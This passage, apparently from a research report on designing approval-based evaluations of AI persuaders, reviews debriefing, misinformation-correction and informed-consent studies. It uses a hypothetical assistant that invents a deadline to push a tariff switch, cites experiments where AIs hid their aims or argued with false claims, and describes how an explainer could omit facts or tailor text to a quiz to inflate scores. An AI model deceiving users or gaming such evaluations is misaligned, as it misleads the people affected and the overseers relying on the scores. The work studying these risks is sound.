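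*What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) describes an early example from Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975). They gave people false feedback on an unfamiliar task, telling them they had done better, worse or about as well as the average student. The feedback still affected people after a standard debriefing, which told them that the researchers had assigned it at random. A longer debriefing that explained the process was better at removing the effect. Later researchers had similar success when they explained how the false-feedback deception worked.

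In their own experiments, Greenspan and Loftus showed students a 45-second video of a theft and then asked leading questions about it. One question mentioned "the woman in the red jacket", though her jacket was gray. Another implied that the thief had stolen a camera, though he had taken a wallet. In the first experiment, a research assistant then read out a typical debriefing, which explained that the study had contained misinformation and why. About five days later, 75% of those who had accepted the red jacket still reported it, and 63% of those who had accepted the camera still reported the camera.

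The second experiment, with 439 students, used an enhanced debriefing. It explained how memory errors arise and can lead witnesses to identify the wrong person, and it reassured students that such errors are normal. It also identified the camera as a false detail but did not mention the jacket. The table shows how many of the students who had at first accepted each false detail still reported it about eight days later.

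| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen camera (named in the enhanced debriefing only) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Everyone who got the enhanced debriefing learned that the study contained misinformation and how misinformation distorts memory, but this did almost nothing to correct their memories of the jacket. Greenspan and Loftus did not test whether naming the camera in a typical debriefing would have helped, and they cite earlier studies in which naming a false item did not always help. Together with the Ross experiment, these findings probably mean that a general explanation helps people let go of a belief once they know it is false, but does not help them work out which of their beliefs are false. For example, a household would not learn from a paragraph on the psychology of urgency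 that the Friday deadline was invented.

Students could not tell that the typical debriefing was incomplete. They rated how well the information explained what had happened on a scale from 1 to 5, and the typical and enhanced versions both averaged 4.4. Yet most of those who had accepted the camera still believed in it a week after the typical version. An explainer could therefore protect the persuader by leaving out the key fact and still be rated highly for clarity.

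In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with political misinformation. After a standard debriefing, people who had seen it often remained worse informed than if they had never seen it. The alternative they tested was to debrief people as soon as possible, give them an informative correction, and require them to affirm that they had seen false information. Across several experiments, they found that this reduced the effects on attitudes and beliefs far better than standard debriefing. This procedure also combines several steps, and only the informative correction concerns what the explanation says.

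Psychologists distinguish a retraction, which states only that a claim was wrong, from a refutation, which also explains why. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) reviews studies in which refutations worked better than retractions, and detailed refutations appeared to work better than one-sentence ones. For the tariff, "the deadline was false" would be a retraction. The full version above is a brief refutation because it gives the actual terms and adds that the assistant had looked them up. It leaves out any claim that the assistant meant to hurry the household, which an explainer often cannot establish.

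### Whether detail can backfire

In *Debunking* (2017), a meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, more detailed corrections were associated with a stronger correction effect, as expected, but also with more persistence of the misinformation. The second result seems to count against detailed corrections. The meta-analysis combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, the samples came from 20 experiments on false news accounts about subjects ranging from a warehouse fire to the supposed "death panels" in the 2010 Affordable Care Act.

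The definitions of the two effects make this less alarming than it sounds. Call the average belief in a falsehood *N* among people who never heard it, *M* among people who heard it, and *C* among people who heard it and then read a correction. Then:

correction effect = *M* − *C*

persistence effect = *C* − *N*

If belief in the Friday deadline averages 10 out of 100 among people who never heard of it, 70 among those who did, and 30 among those who then read a correction, the correction effect is 40 and the persistence effect is 20. Together they equal 60, which is *M* − *N*, the effect of the misinformation itself. So when two corrections follow the same falsehood, the one with the larger correction effect must have the smaller persistence effect. More detail can be correlated with larger values of both only if the detailed corrections tended to follow falsehoods with larger effects, or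 if the two correlations come from different sets of experiments.

Either explanation is plausible. Researchers may well write longer corrections for more elaborate stories, and many experiments in this field measure only one of the two effects. A detailed correction may also reinforce the falsehood by repeating it, but this cannot produce both correlations by itself, because it would weaken the correction effect for any given falsehood. Chan's team still advises against dwelling on arguments that support the misinformation, and an explainer can easily follow that advice. The full version mentions the Friday deadline once and corrects it in the next sentence.

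The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 2017 analysis put the correction effect at 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations and persistence at 0.75 to 1.06. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, report a correction effect of only 0.39 for misinformation about science. They also found signs of publication bias in research on both correction and persistence. Researchers may leave studies unpublished when a correction fails or when little misinformation persists. In both lines of work, corrections still help but usually don't remove all of the misinformation's effect, so some households will probably still be influenced by the deadline even after a good explanation.

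### When a true explanation makes honest persuasion sound sinister

So far the danger has been an explanation that is too kind. An accurate explanation can also be too harsh. Here is one for the usage assistant:

> An AI system, instructed to make you switch tariff, analyzed your personal data to find the argument most likely to work on you.

And here is another:

> An AI system set up to persuade customers to switch tariff looked at your meter readings. It found that you use most of your electricity at night and argued that a tariff with cheap night-time power would lower your bill.

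The first version contains no false statements, but many people who would accept the assistant's conduct after reading the second version would object to it after reading the first. An evaluator who used the first version would find that honest persuasion scores badly.

Something like this may have affected the chatbot in the Rauchfleisch and Jungherr experiment. The researchers instructed it to lead with evidence and build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals", and nearly all of its claims passed a fact check. Yet people who read the fuller card found the conversation more manipulative. They were arguably right, since the researchers had also told the chatbot to hide its aim, and most people would count that against a human canvasser too. But the card opened with a highlighted warning, which could make any argument look like a trick. The experiment had no condition in which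 the chatbot was open about its purpose, so it cannot show how much of the disapproval was deserved.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry that disclosure could discourage governments and other institutions from using chatbots to inform people, since the public may think worse of whoever is behind them. In an approval-based evaluation, if the wording of the explanation lowers approval of honest and dishonest persuaders alike, a developer gains little approval by making a system more honest. Training on that approval could also make a system's advice worse. For example, a usage assistant that loses approval whenever the explanation mentions personal data might learn to stop reading the meter and give everyone the same sales pitch.

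### Keeping the wording fair

The simplest safeguard is a fixed template. Every explanation would answer the same questions in the same order: what the AI was trying to do, what it knew about you, how it tried to persuade you, what it told you that was false, and what it left out that could have changed your mind. If the explainer found no false statements, it would have to say so. A template makes omissions harder because readers can more easily notice a question left blank than a sentence missing from free-form text.

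Some psychologists already debrief people this way. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (2024), a study of social exclusion, some participants stopped receiving the ball in an online game and believed that other players were leaving them out. All participants later read a standardized text stating that the other players did not exist, that a computer had run the game from a script, and that chance had decided whether they would keep getting the ball. Each statement corrected a specific false belief. But the researchers had written a single deception and knew all of it in advance. A persuader may use tactics that no heading covers, so evaluators would need an open question at the end and regular revisions.

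Even with a template, evaluators still have to choose the words under each heading. "Pressed you to decide", "encouraged you to decide" and "reminded you to decide" could all describe the same messages. Evaluators can test such wordings in advance on people who never talked to the persuader, asking them what happened and how acceptable it was. If two wordings lead to the same answers about the facts but different answers about acceptability, the difference comes from tone. The test cannot show which wording is neutral, and it is often best to drop the loaded verb and quote the assistant's message.

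Evaluators can probably make an explanation less alarming without leaving people more likely to believe the falsehood. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites evidence that corrections worked equally well in an uncivil, affirming or neutral tone. That evidence concerns beliefs, and tone may matter much more when people are judging whether somebody treated them acceptably.

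Evaluators can also write explanations in the same format for an honest persuader and compare the scores. Suppose a harshly worded template gives the usage assistant 50% approval and the deadline assistant 20%, while a mild one gives them 85% and 55%. Neither assistant's score can be trusted on its own, but the gap is 30 points both times. A gap that stays the same under different wordings is better evidence than any single percentage. Comparing scores also helps evaluators find templates that omit too much. If both assistants receive explanations like the medium version above, which omits whether a deadline was real, the gap may nearly vanish. The method assumes that wording affects both persuaders about equally. This can fail, as in the personal-data example, where a phrase about analyzing data would lower only the usage assistant's score.

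The remaining safeguard is to write several acceptable wordings and assign them to households at random. This shows how far the score depends on phrasing. It also makes it harder for a company to pick the most flattering text afterwards, or for a persuader to adapt to one particular text. The price is precision. If 300 households divide evenly among three wordings, each wording has 100 verdicts. When approval is about 40%, the standard error of each score, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

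√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049

That is about 5 percentage points. Two wordings would have to differ by roughly 14 points for evaluators to be fairly confident that the difference was not due to chance. Evaluators would miss small effects of wording in a study of this size, though the average across the three wordings would still use data from all 300 households.

### Revealing the explanation in stages

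Even when the wording is fair, people can react to the same facts in very different ways. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat over several weeks with Day, an AI companion that followed a hidden strategy. Under one strategy, Day dug persistently into a subject, and under the other it got "bored" and moved on. The researchers changed the strategy during the study, so most participants experienced both.

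In the interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed in stages how Day worked. For the first 20 minutes, participants went through their own chats and picked out notable moments, while the researchers disclosed nothing. For the next ten minutes, they read extracts from other people's chats, and many began to suspect a pattern. The researchers then showed them the psychological profile the system had built of them, its notes on how to talk to them, its stored memories and its goals for future conversations.

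This last stage changed how all 22 participants saw their earlier conversations, but they drew different conclusions. One was glad that the design had kept the chat from becoming dull. Another decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". A third thought it made no difference, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Half of the participants looked more critically at moments when Day had seemed to adapt to them. One had believed that Day had learned not to go deeper, but the strategy in use at the time never went deep with anyone.

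It was a small study of mostly young people, whom the researchers found through personal contacts. Day was not trying to sell or promote anything, and participants did not give approval scores. Still, Yun and colleagues offer a useful procedure. Evaluators could reveal an explanation one level at a time and ask for a verdict after each. If approval of the deadline assistant is 80% after households learn its aim, 75% after they learn its method and 30% after they learn that the deadline was false, the evaluators know that the false deadline caused most of the drop. They could not learn this from a single score after the full explanation.

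A household asked for its verdict a third time may suspect that bad news is coming, or may stick to its first answer to look consistent. A sensible compromise would be to give the explanation in stages to a minority of households and all at once to the rest. If the two groups' final scores differ, the staging has influenced the verdict.

### How much detail resists gaming, and what it costs

The evidence favors an explanation that covers the first four items and states each important falsehood or omission next to the correct fact. Shorter versions make the score easy to inflate. Most people learn nothing new from being told only that an AI was involved. Adding the aim helps, but it does not distinguish the usage assistant from the deadline assistant, which has the same aim. Even if the explanation also gives the method, people can still mistake an invented deadline for a real one. The general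 effects should get a sentence at most, since they do not help people identify what was false, and a lecture on manipulation could prejudice them against an honest persuader.

In the tariff case, the full version takes perhaps ten seconds longer to read than the medium one (84 words against 41). The difference grows with the number of things to correct. The chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used would have given an explainer little to correct. The median conversation contained seven checkable claims, and in about three-quarters of the conversations that had any, every claim passed the fact check. By contrast, a persuader that made 40 claims and got 30% of them wrong would leave twelve falsehoods to name. Few people would read twelve corrections carefully, but if the explanation names only the worst three, the most dishonest persuaders benefit most from the limit. One solution is to give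 the total first ("it told you twelve things that were false") and then name the falsehoods most relevant to the decision. Households would probably go on believing some of the falsehoods left unnamed, as the students did with the red jacket.

There is little direct evidence on how much detail people will tolerate. Students who read Greenspan and Loftus's longer debriefings reported paying as much attention as those who read a short closing message. But they were rating their own attention, and the researchers had split the text into short pages and made them stay on each one for several seconds. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of people shown a label correctly recalled it afterwards, compared with 79.1% of those shown a fuller card disclosing the chatbot's purpose. Averaged over everyone who received it, the card reduced persuasion by about 6.7 points compared with the label.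 The researchers estimate a reduction of about 8.6 points among those who took it in, so inattention may have reduced the card's effect by more than a fifth.

A common suggestion is to keep the main text short and let people ask for more. McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson (2012), in *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, describe this as the existing recommendation for online research and note that no study had yet compared ways of doing it. Smith and colleagues also chose a layered format for their DISARM interface. Yun and colleagues want chatbots to explain how they work when asked, partly because some people would rather not know. One of their participants feared that he would be "constantly thinking about it" if he knew how Day worked.

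Leaving the details optional is reasonable in a companion app. In an approval-based evaluation, though, a household that never opens the second layer bases its verdict on the first layer alone, so whoever decides what goes there strongly influences the score. The false deadline has to be in the first layer, where everyone will read it, but the transcript, the full instructions and the minor errors can go behind a link.

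## Checking that people understood the explanation

A household can read that the Friday deadline was false and still not understand it. A comprehension check should catch this before evaluators ask for the verdict, but some checks require much more of people than others.

### Four kinds of check

Evaluators can test whether people remember getting an explanation, recall its content, can restate it in their own words, or can apply it to their own conversation. Medical staff call restating "teach-back". The patient explains the procedure to the clinician, who corrects any mistakes. The table gives one test item of each kind for the deadline assistant.

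| What it tests | Item | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | "Did you read an explanation of how the assistant tried to persuade you?" | Notice that a text appeared |
| Recalling | "According to the explanation, when did the offer close? On Friday / At the end of the month / It had no closing date" | Guess, or recognize a phrase |
| Restating | "Tell a friend, in your own words, how the assistant tried to persuade you and whether anything it said was untrue." | Copy the explanation's wording |
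| Applying | "Here is your conversation. Highlight a message in which the assistant used the method you just read about." | Search for the word "Friday" |

Checking whether people remember a disclosure is too weak a test of understanding. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 97.8% of the people shown the AI label recalled it, but the label made no difference to how much the chatbot changed their views. Testing whether people recall the content of an explanation is better, but they can know a fact without being able to use it. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* compares two ways of explaining a study to possible participants. Both groups got about 90% of the eleven factual questions right, but only about 35% of people in each group correctly answered the one question that required an inference. That question may have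 been a bad one, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A similar question for the tariff would be "If you had waited until Monday, could you still have signed up on the same terms?" It is useful in telephone interviews, where evaluators can't easily show people a transcript. The highlighting task, which needs a transcript, is the most demanding of the four. It also works for an honest persuader, since a household that talked to the usage assistant would highlight the message about its night-time electricity. The answer key should accept any reasonable choice, because even the DISARM researchers often disagreed about tactics, and a household that picks an unexpected message may not be wrong. For the deadline assistant, any of the four messages that mention Friday should count.

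Evaluators also need to separate understanding an explanation from believing it. A household might correctly report that the explanation called the deadline false, but think the explainer was mistaken. It would pass the check, but its verdict would still be about an assistant it believes told the truth. Also asking "Do you yourself think the offer closed on Friday?" would identify these households. Evaluators shouldn't fail them for their answer, but should count them separately.

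### How much people usually understand

The best evidence comes from informed consent in medicine and medical research, but it is only a rough guide. The full explanation of the deadline assistant should be easier to understand than a consent form, because it is one short paragraph about a conversation the household has just had, while consent forms run to thousands of words and describe something that has not happened yet. However, people may not want to believe that an assistant fooled them.

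*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had joined clinical trials or whose children had, and found that understanding had not improved in 30 years. About three-quarters understood that they could withdraw at any time (75.8%) and that they were taking part in research (74.7%). Only 52.1% understood randomization, in which chance decides who gets which treatment.

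The share of participants who appeared to understand depended on the type of question. While 67.0% understood the risks and side effects, only 54.9% could name a risk. When researchers used open-ended questions, fewer people showed that they understood the study's purpose or their right to withdraw. Tam and colleagues suggest that a short list of possible answers lets people do well without thinking clearly about the issue.

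Guessing is part of the problem, and evaluators can correct for it roughly. If *c* is the share of people who answer correctly and *g* is the chance of guessing right, the share who know the answer is:

*k* = (*c* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If 75% of households answer a true/false question about the deadline correctly, the estimated share who knew the answer is *k* = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 50%. With three equally tempting options, the same 75% would mean that about 63% knew. The formula assumes that everyone who doesn't know guesses blindly, but households that still believe in the deadline will choose "Friday" with confidence, so the formula can underestimate *k*.

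### Why people cannot certify their own understanding

People usually say yes when asked whether they understood, so asking them is much simpler than testing them but less reliable. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026), 334 adults read a consent form for a hypothetical stroke-prevention study. Afterwards, 95.2% felt well or very well informed, but the average score on 14 questions was 71.4%. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, also found a gap between how well people thought they understood and how well they did.

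Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied a general form of this overconfidence in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower because the attempt had exposed gaps people had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker or absent when they asked about facts, procedures or film plots.

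Households may be fairly good at telling whether they know a simple fact, such as that the offer had no closing date. They may be worse at telling whether they understand how a false deadline changes a decision, which is more like understanding how a zipper works. People may nod at the phrase "created a sense of urgency" and then find that they can't say how the urgency affected them. If evaluators want a self-rating at all, they should collect it after the household has tried to restate the explanation. The illusion could be smaller here than in these experiments, which used devices unrelated to persuasion and tested people who had not just read how those devices worked.

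Asking "Do you have any questions?" does not reliably check understanding, since people who have missed something may not know what to ask. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff reported confirming participants' understanding, but most did so by asking whether there were any questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, cited in the same article, found that nobody confirmed the participant's understanding in nearly 83% of them.

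### Simpler texts, quizzes and teach-back

Two large trials of simpler consent forms disagree. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) studied 4,229 people deciding whether to join a real HIV treatment trial. Some clinics used a standard form of 5,927 words, and others used a concise one of 1,821 words. The main question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early, and the right answer was a random method like flipping a coin. With the standard form, 82.0% of people answered correctly, compared with 80.2% with the concise form, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

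Emanuel and colleagues did find an improvement, but only with the medium form.

| Form in the stroke study | Words | School grade needed to read it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (the original) | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the concise form in the HIV trial was only about one school grade easier to read than the standard one (9.2 against 10.3). Staff in that trial also talked to the participants, which may have made up for a difficult text. The setting probably matters too. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) found in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* that improved forms raised scores by 2.23 standard deviations in simulated studies, but by only 0.57 in real ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. A household that has actually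 switched tariff is more like the HIV patients than like people imagining a stroke study. Plain words and short sentences are still worth using, since they did no harm in either trial. The short form's result is a reason not to simplify a text by leaving things out.

Another approach is to quiz people, correct their mistakes and quiz them again. Sudore and colleagues (2006), in *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients*, did this with 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy. Staff read them a simple consent form, asked seven questions, explained again whatever they got wrong, and repeated the process. The share who had answered everything correctly rose from 28% the first time to 80% after the second round and 98% by the end.

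These numbers are encouraging, but they may overstate what people learned. The questions were true/false, according to the National Academies' *Informed Consent and Health Literacy* (2015), so anyone who remembers being corrected on an item knows the answer if it comes up again. *Study needed on consent process* reports that Flory and Emanuel made a similar complaint in a 2004 review. All five trials of quizzes with feedback raised scores, but they taught and tested people with exactly the same wording, so the gains could reflect "rote memorization". Nishimura and colleagues included only randomized trials and found an improvement in one of three. In that trial, elderly volunteers who could repeat the same quiz up to three times scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others.

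The evidence on teach-back is also mixed. Glaser, Nouri and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent*, reviewed 52 studies of consent to medical and surgical procedures. Conversations that included teach-back or a quiz with feedback improved understanding in all three trials that tested them. Interactive digital tools did so in 11 of 13 cases, and written materials in only 6 of 14. But three trials is a small sample, 44% of the studies had a high risk of bias, and 81% measured understanding with an unvalidated test.

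Reviews of teach-back in patient education also disagree about whether it improves knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* found that knowledge was among the outcomes that improved most consistently, and in one heart-failure study the gain was still present after 90 days. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, however, cites a recent meta-analysis of adult patients and care partners that found no consistent effect on knowledge. It adds that studies define teach-back quite differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

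Evaluators need teach-back to improve understanding less than doctors do, since they can also use it just to measure understanding. A household could type two sentences, and a scorer who doesn't know which assistant the household talked to could check for two facts: the assistant said the offer closed on Friday, and the offer had no closing date. Spelling and style should not count. Some people who understood will still write too little to pass, so it is sensible to let them answer aloud or highlight the correct text instead.

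### What to do with people who fail

Suppose 1,000 people read the explanation and 600 pass the check. Of those who pass, 80% approve, which is 480 people. Of the 400 who fail, 50% approve, which is 200 people. If the evaluators drop the failures, the score is 480 / 600 = 80%. If they keep everyone, it is 680 / 1,000 = 68%. The gap depends on the share who fail, *f*, and on how differently the two groups judge:

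score of passers − score of everyone = *f* × (approval among passers − approval among failures)

Here it is 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.12, or 12 points. People who misunderstood the explanation can also approve more often than those who understood it. If people who misunderstand the deadline assistant's explanation still believe in the deadline, perhaps 80% of them approve, compared with 30% of those who understood. Excluding the people who misunderstood would then lower the score from 50% to 30%.

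There is a good argument for excluding people who fail the comprehension check, because an approval verdict is supposed to be a judgment of a method the person understands. But the 80% approval rate describes only the 600 people who passed. To apply it to all 1,000, evaluators have to assume that the other 400 would have approved at the same rate if they had understood, which they can't check from the data. Because 40% of people failed, the possible rate of informed approval spans 40 points, from 48% if none of the 400 would have approved to 88% if all of them would have.

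Medical researchers do exclude people who fail to understand the explanation. In the protocol for *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, staff explain again after each wrong answer, and anyone who still fails after three attempts cannot join. That rule protects patients from entering a study they don't understand. In an approval-based evaluation, the persuader has already influenced the person before this check. People who struggle with the explanation may also be easier to mislead, so excluding them could remove from the score the people who most need protection from the deadline assistant.

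Re-explaining and retesting narrows the range of possible scores. If evaluators got 98% of people to pass, as Sudore's team did, the remaining 2% could shift the score by at most 2 points. An online evaluation will probably get a lower pass rate than staff who sit down with people one at a time. Repeating the explanation could also push people towards disapproval. A household told three times that the deadline was false may conclude that the evaluators want it to object.

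Evaluators can measure that risk by dividing the 400 failures at random. Half would read a second explanation and take another test before giving a verdict, while the other half would give a verdict at once and get the second explanation afterwards. With 200 people in each half and approval near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so evaluators could detect an effect of 10 points or more. They could not tell from this comparison whether better understanding or repetition had caused the effect. To help separate the two, they could also give the second explanation to some people who passed the first time. These people had already understood the first explanation, so any change in their approval would probably come from repetition.

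Reporting both figures takes no extra work and prevents the evaluators from choosing the more flattering one later. If readers learn that 60% passed at the first attempt, that 80% of those approved, and that 68% of everyone approved, they can see how much the score depends on how failures are treated. So the best rule is to re-explain a fixed number of times, keep everyone in the data, and publish both scores with the pass rate. But a developer who trains a system on approval has to pick one number, and dropping failures would reward the system for confusing people who are likely to object. It would be safer to count only people who both understood and approved, here 480 out of 1,000, because confusing people could not raise that number. This is unfair to an honest persuader whose method is hard to explain, but it at least gives the developer a reason to explain it better.

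### How a check can be gamed

An explainer that knows the quiz questions in advance can tailor its explanation to them. If the quiz covers only the deadline, the explainer can state in bold that the deadline was false and leave the higher daytime price for the last line. Households would pass, and many would give a verdict without having noticed the price. Tailoring can therefore obscure facts that the quiz leaves out, though in this case it also makes the explainer state clearly that the deadline was false.

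Whoever writes the quiz can also make it so easy that almost any explanation passes. Nearly every household could answer "Were you talking to an AI?", and a company could then announce that 98% of its customers understood how the assistant had persuaded them. Nishimura and colleagues found consent trials in which both groups scored below 50% on average and others in which both scored in the high 80s, which suggests that some tests were much harder than others. A pass mark can also hide a serious mistake. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, 86.4% of 884 participants reached the threshold of five correct answers out of seven. With that threshold, a household could get the deadline question wrong and still pass. Passing should therefore require a correct answer to the question about the most important falsehood.

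A hard quiz creates a different problem by changing who is counted in the score. In the HIV trial, 73.4% of people who had not finished high school understood randomization, compared with 93.3% of those with postgraduate education. Suppose a quiz had four questions of that difficulty and people had to get them all right to pass. If the answers were independent, 29% of the less educated people and 76% of the postgraduates would pass. In practice, someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right, so the gap would be smaller, though probably still wider than for a single question. Evaluators can give more weight to the less educated people who pass, but this can't correct for unmeasured traits.

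One such trait is sympathy for the persuader. A household that enjoyed the conversation may read the explanation patiently, while an annoyed one clicks through it and fails. The consent studies offer no evidence on this, but badly chosen questions would certainly make unsympathetic households more likely to fail. For example, the only accepted answer to why the assistant mentioned Friday might be "to help you decide in time". Households that think the assistant was tricking them would fail, and if the evaluators dropped everyone who failed, the score would exclude these critics. Questions should therefore cover only what the assistant said and what was true, and households should judge its motives and fairness in their verdicts.

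Having a third party write the questions removes the most obvious conflict of interest, if the third party works from the transcript and the tariff's terms and doesn't see the explanation first. Someone who starts from the explanation won't ask about anything it omits. The third party should also try the questions on people who haven't read the explanation. If 85% of them can answer a question, a correct answer shows little about whether the explanation worked. The third party's independence also depends on who pays it, as it does with human analysts.

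Drawing questions at random makes it harder for an explainer to cover only what the quiz tests. If the third party prepares ten questions and each household answers three, an explainer cannot safely neglect any of the ten facts. Among 300 households, about 90 would answer the question about the daytime price, enough to estimate the share who know it to within roughly 10 percentage points either way. However, some households would get harder questions than others, so a fixed pass mark would be unfair. A reasonable compromise is to base the pass on the compulsory question about the main falsehood and use the random questions to test the explanation itself. The consent literature offers little guidance on either safeguard. Random drawing would also lose much of its value if an explainer could learn the whole pool over many rounds of training, so the third party would have to keep replacing questions.

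These results would also help evaluators find the cause of a failure. If most households fail the same question, the most likely cause is a bad explanation or a bad question. Evaluators should then fix whichever it is and start again with new households before reporting any approval score.

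## What to ask, whom to ask and what to compare the answers with

A household that has passed the comprehension check knows the Friday deadline was false. If evaluators then ask about the deadline assistant, the household might say that it enjoyed the conversation, objects to the lie, and wants to keep the tariff. These answers are compatible, so the approval score depends heavily on which one the evaluators count.

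### Five questions with different answers

The table lists five questions that evaluators might ask the 300 households that switched after talking to each assistant. The percentages of favorable answers are invented to show how much the results could differ.

| What it measures | Question | Usage assistant | Deadline assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How satisfied were you with the assistant?" (before the explanation) | 85% | 85% |
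| Belief | "Do you think the new tariff will lower your bill?" | 80% | 55% |
| Acceptability | "Was the way the assistant tried to persuade you acceptable or unacceptable?" | 80% | 30% |
| Prior agreement | "Would you have agreed beforehand to an assistant persuading you in this way?" | 60% | 10% |
| Reversal | "If you could cancel today at no cost, would you keep the tariff or cancel it?" | 90% | 75% |

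Households give a verdict of approval only when they answer the acceptability question. They answer the satisfaction question before they know that the assistant lied about Friday. The belief question is mostly about the tariff, which may suit a household however it came to sign up. A household that uses most of its electricity at night can work out that the tariff saves money even after learning of the lie.

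Asking about prior agreement sets a stricter standard, and it could reduce support for the usage assistant too. It read the household's meter data, and someone happy with its advice might still have refused permission for that. The reversal question is the most practical of the five but has the least to do with the method. A household may keep the tariff because it is cheap and still object to the invented deadline. Another may cancel because somebody will be working from home this winter, despite having no complaint about the usage assistant. An evaluator who counted only cancellations would misjudge both.

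Small changes in wording matter. Some households will deny that the assistant persuaded them, so asking how it "tried to persuade you" is better. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, so offering "acceptable or unacceptable" is safer than asking whether they agree that the method was acceptable. For beliefs, evaluators should use the same words before and after the conversation and ask about confidence separately, as in the questionnaire from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). After learning about the deadline, a household might still think the tariff is cheaper but be much less sure.

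### Why satisfaction misleads before disclosure

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

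People whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory liked it better than people whom it had argued out of one. They gave it higher scores for telling them things they had not heard before (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and for being collaborative (0.83 against 0.41 on a scale from -2 to 2), and they found its arguments stronger. Both groups thought it about equally unbiased. But 26.5% of the claims for the theories were rated false in a fact check, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them. The second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, showed a similar pattern.

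Costello and colleagues suggest this happened because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against the theory challenged their judgment, while one that argued for it agreed with them. If they are right, people's satisfaction partly reflects being agreed with. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because a pooled analysis of all four experiments found slightly higher ratings for the AIs that argued against the theories, although the paper's abstract reports the opposite. But in every experiment people rated the AI before they learned whether it had deceived them, so they could not take the deception into account.

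After the AI had argued people into believing a theory, the researchers told them that it might have used false information. A second AI, which had the transcript and the first one's instructions, then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and ended up 5.8 points lower than before either conversation. In the fourth experiment, people whom an AI had argued out of a theory also had a corrective conversation, and their beliefs stayed changed. Asking about the belief again after an explanation can therefore help to separate persuasion that depended on falsehoods from persuasion that did not. It is less useful when the persuader misleads with true but selective facts, because there is less to correct. The researchers did not ask people to rate the first AI again, so the experiments do not show whether they also withdrew their praise. In the DISARM experiment,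 people did rate the advice again, and their opinion of it fell only part of the way.

### A book or a dollar

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to providing a behavioral verdict. In the study, 2,012 American eBook readers each chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored". In one group, the AI listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one. In another, the researchers told the AI to push the sponsored books, and 61.2% chose one.

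People rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 whether or not the AI was trying to steer them, so a satisfaction survey would have found no difference between the two groups. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to steer reported noticing any bias.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. The researchers told them about the sponsorship, identified the sponsored books, and offered the same choice again. Each group in the table had about 400 people.

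| Group | Kept the book before | Kept it after | Switched to cash | Switched to the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people | 5 people |
| AI, sponsored books first | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 | 1 |
| AI told to persuade | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 | 5 |
| AI told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 | 3 |
| AI told to persuade and hide it | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 | 3 |

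After participants learned how the AI had steered them, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, a net loss of roughly one keeper in seven. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the AI had generated genuine conviction, since most keepers stood by their choice. That may be true, but the result has other possible explanations.

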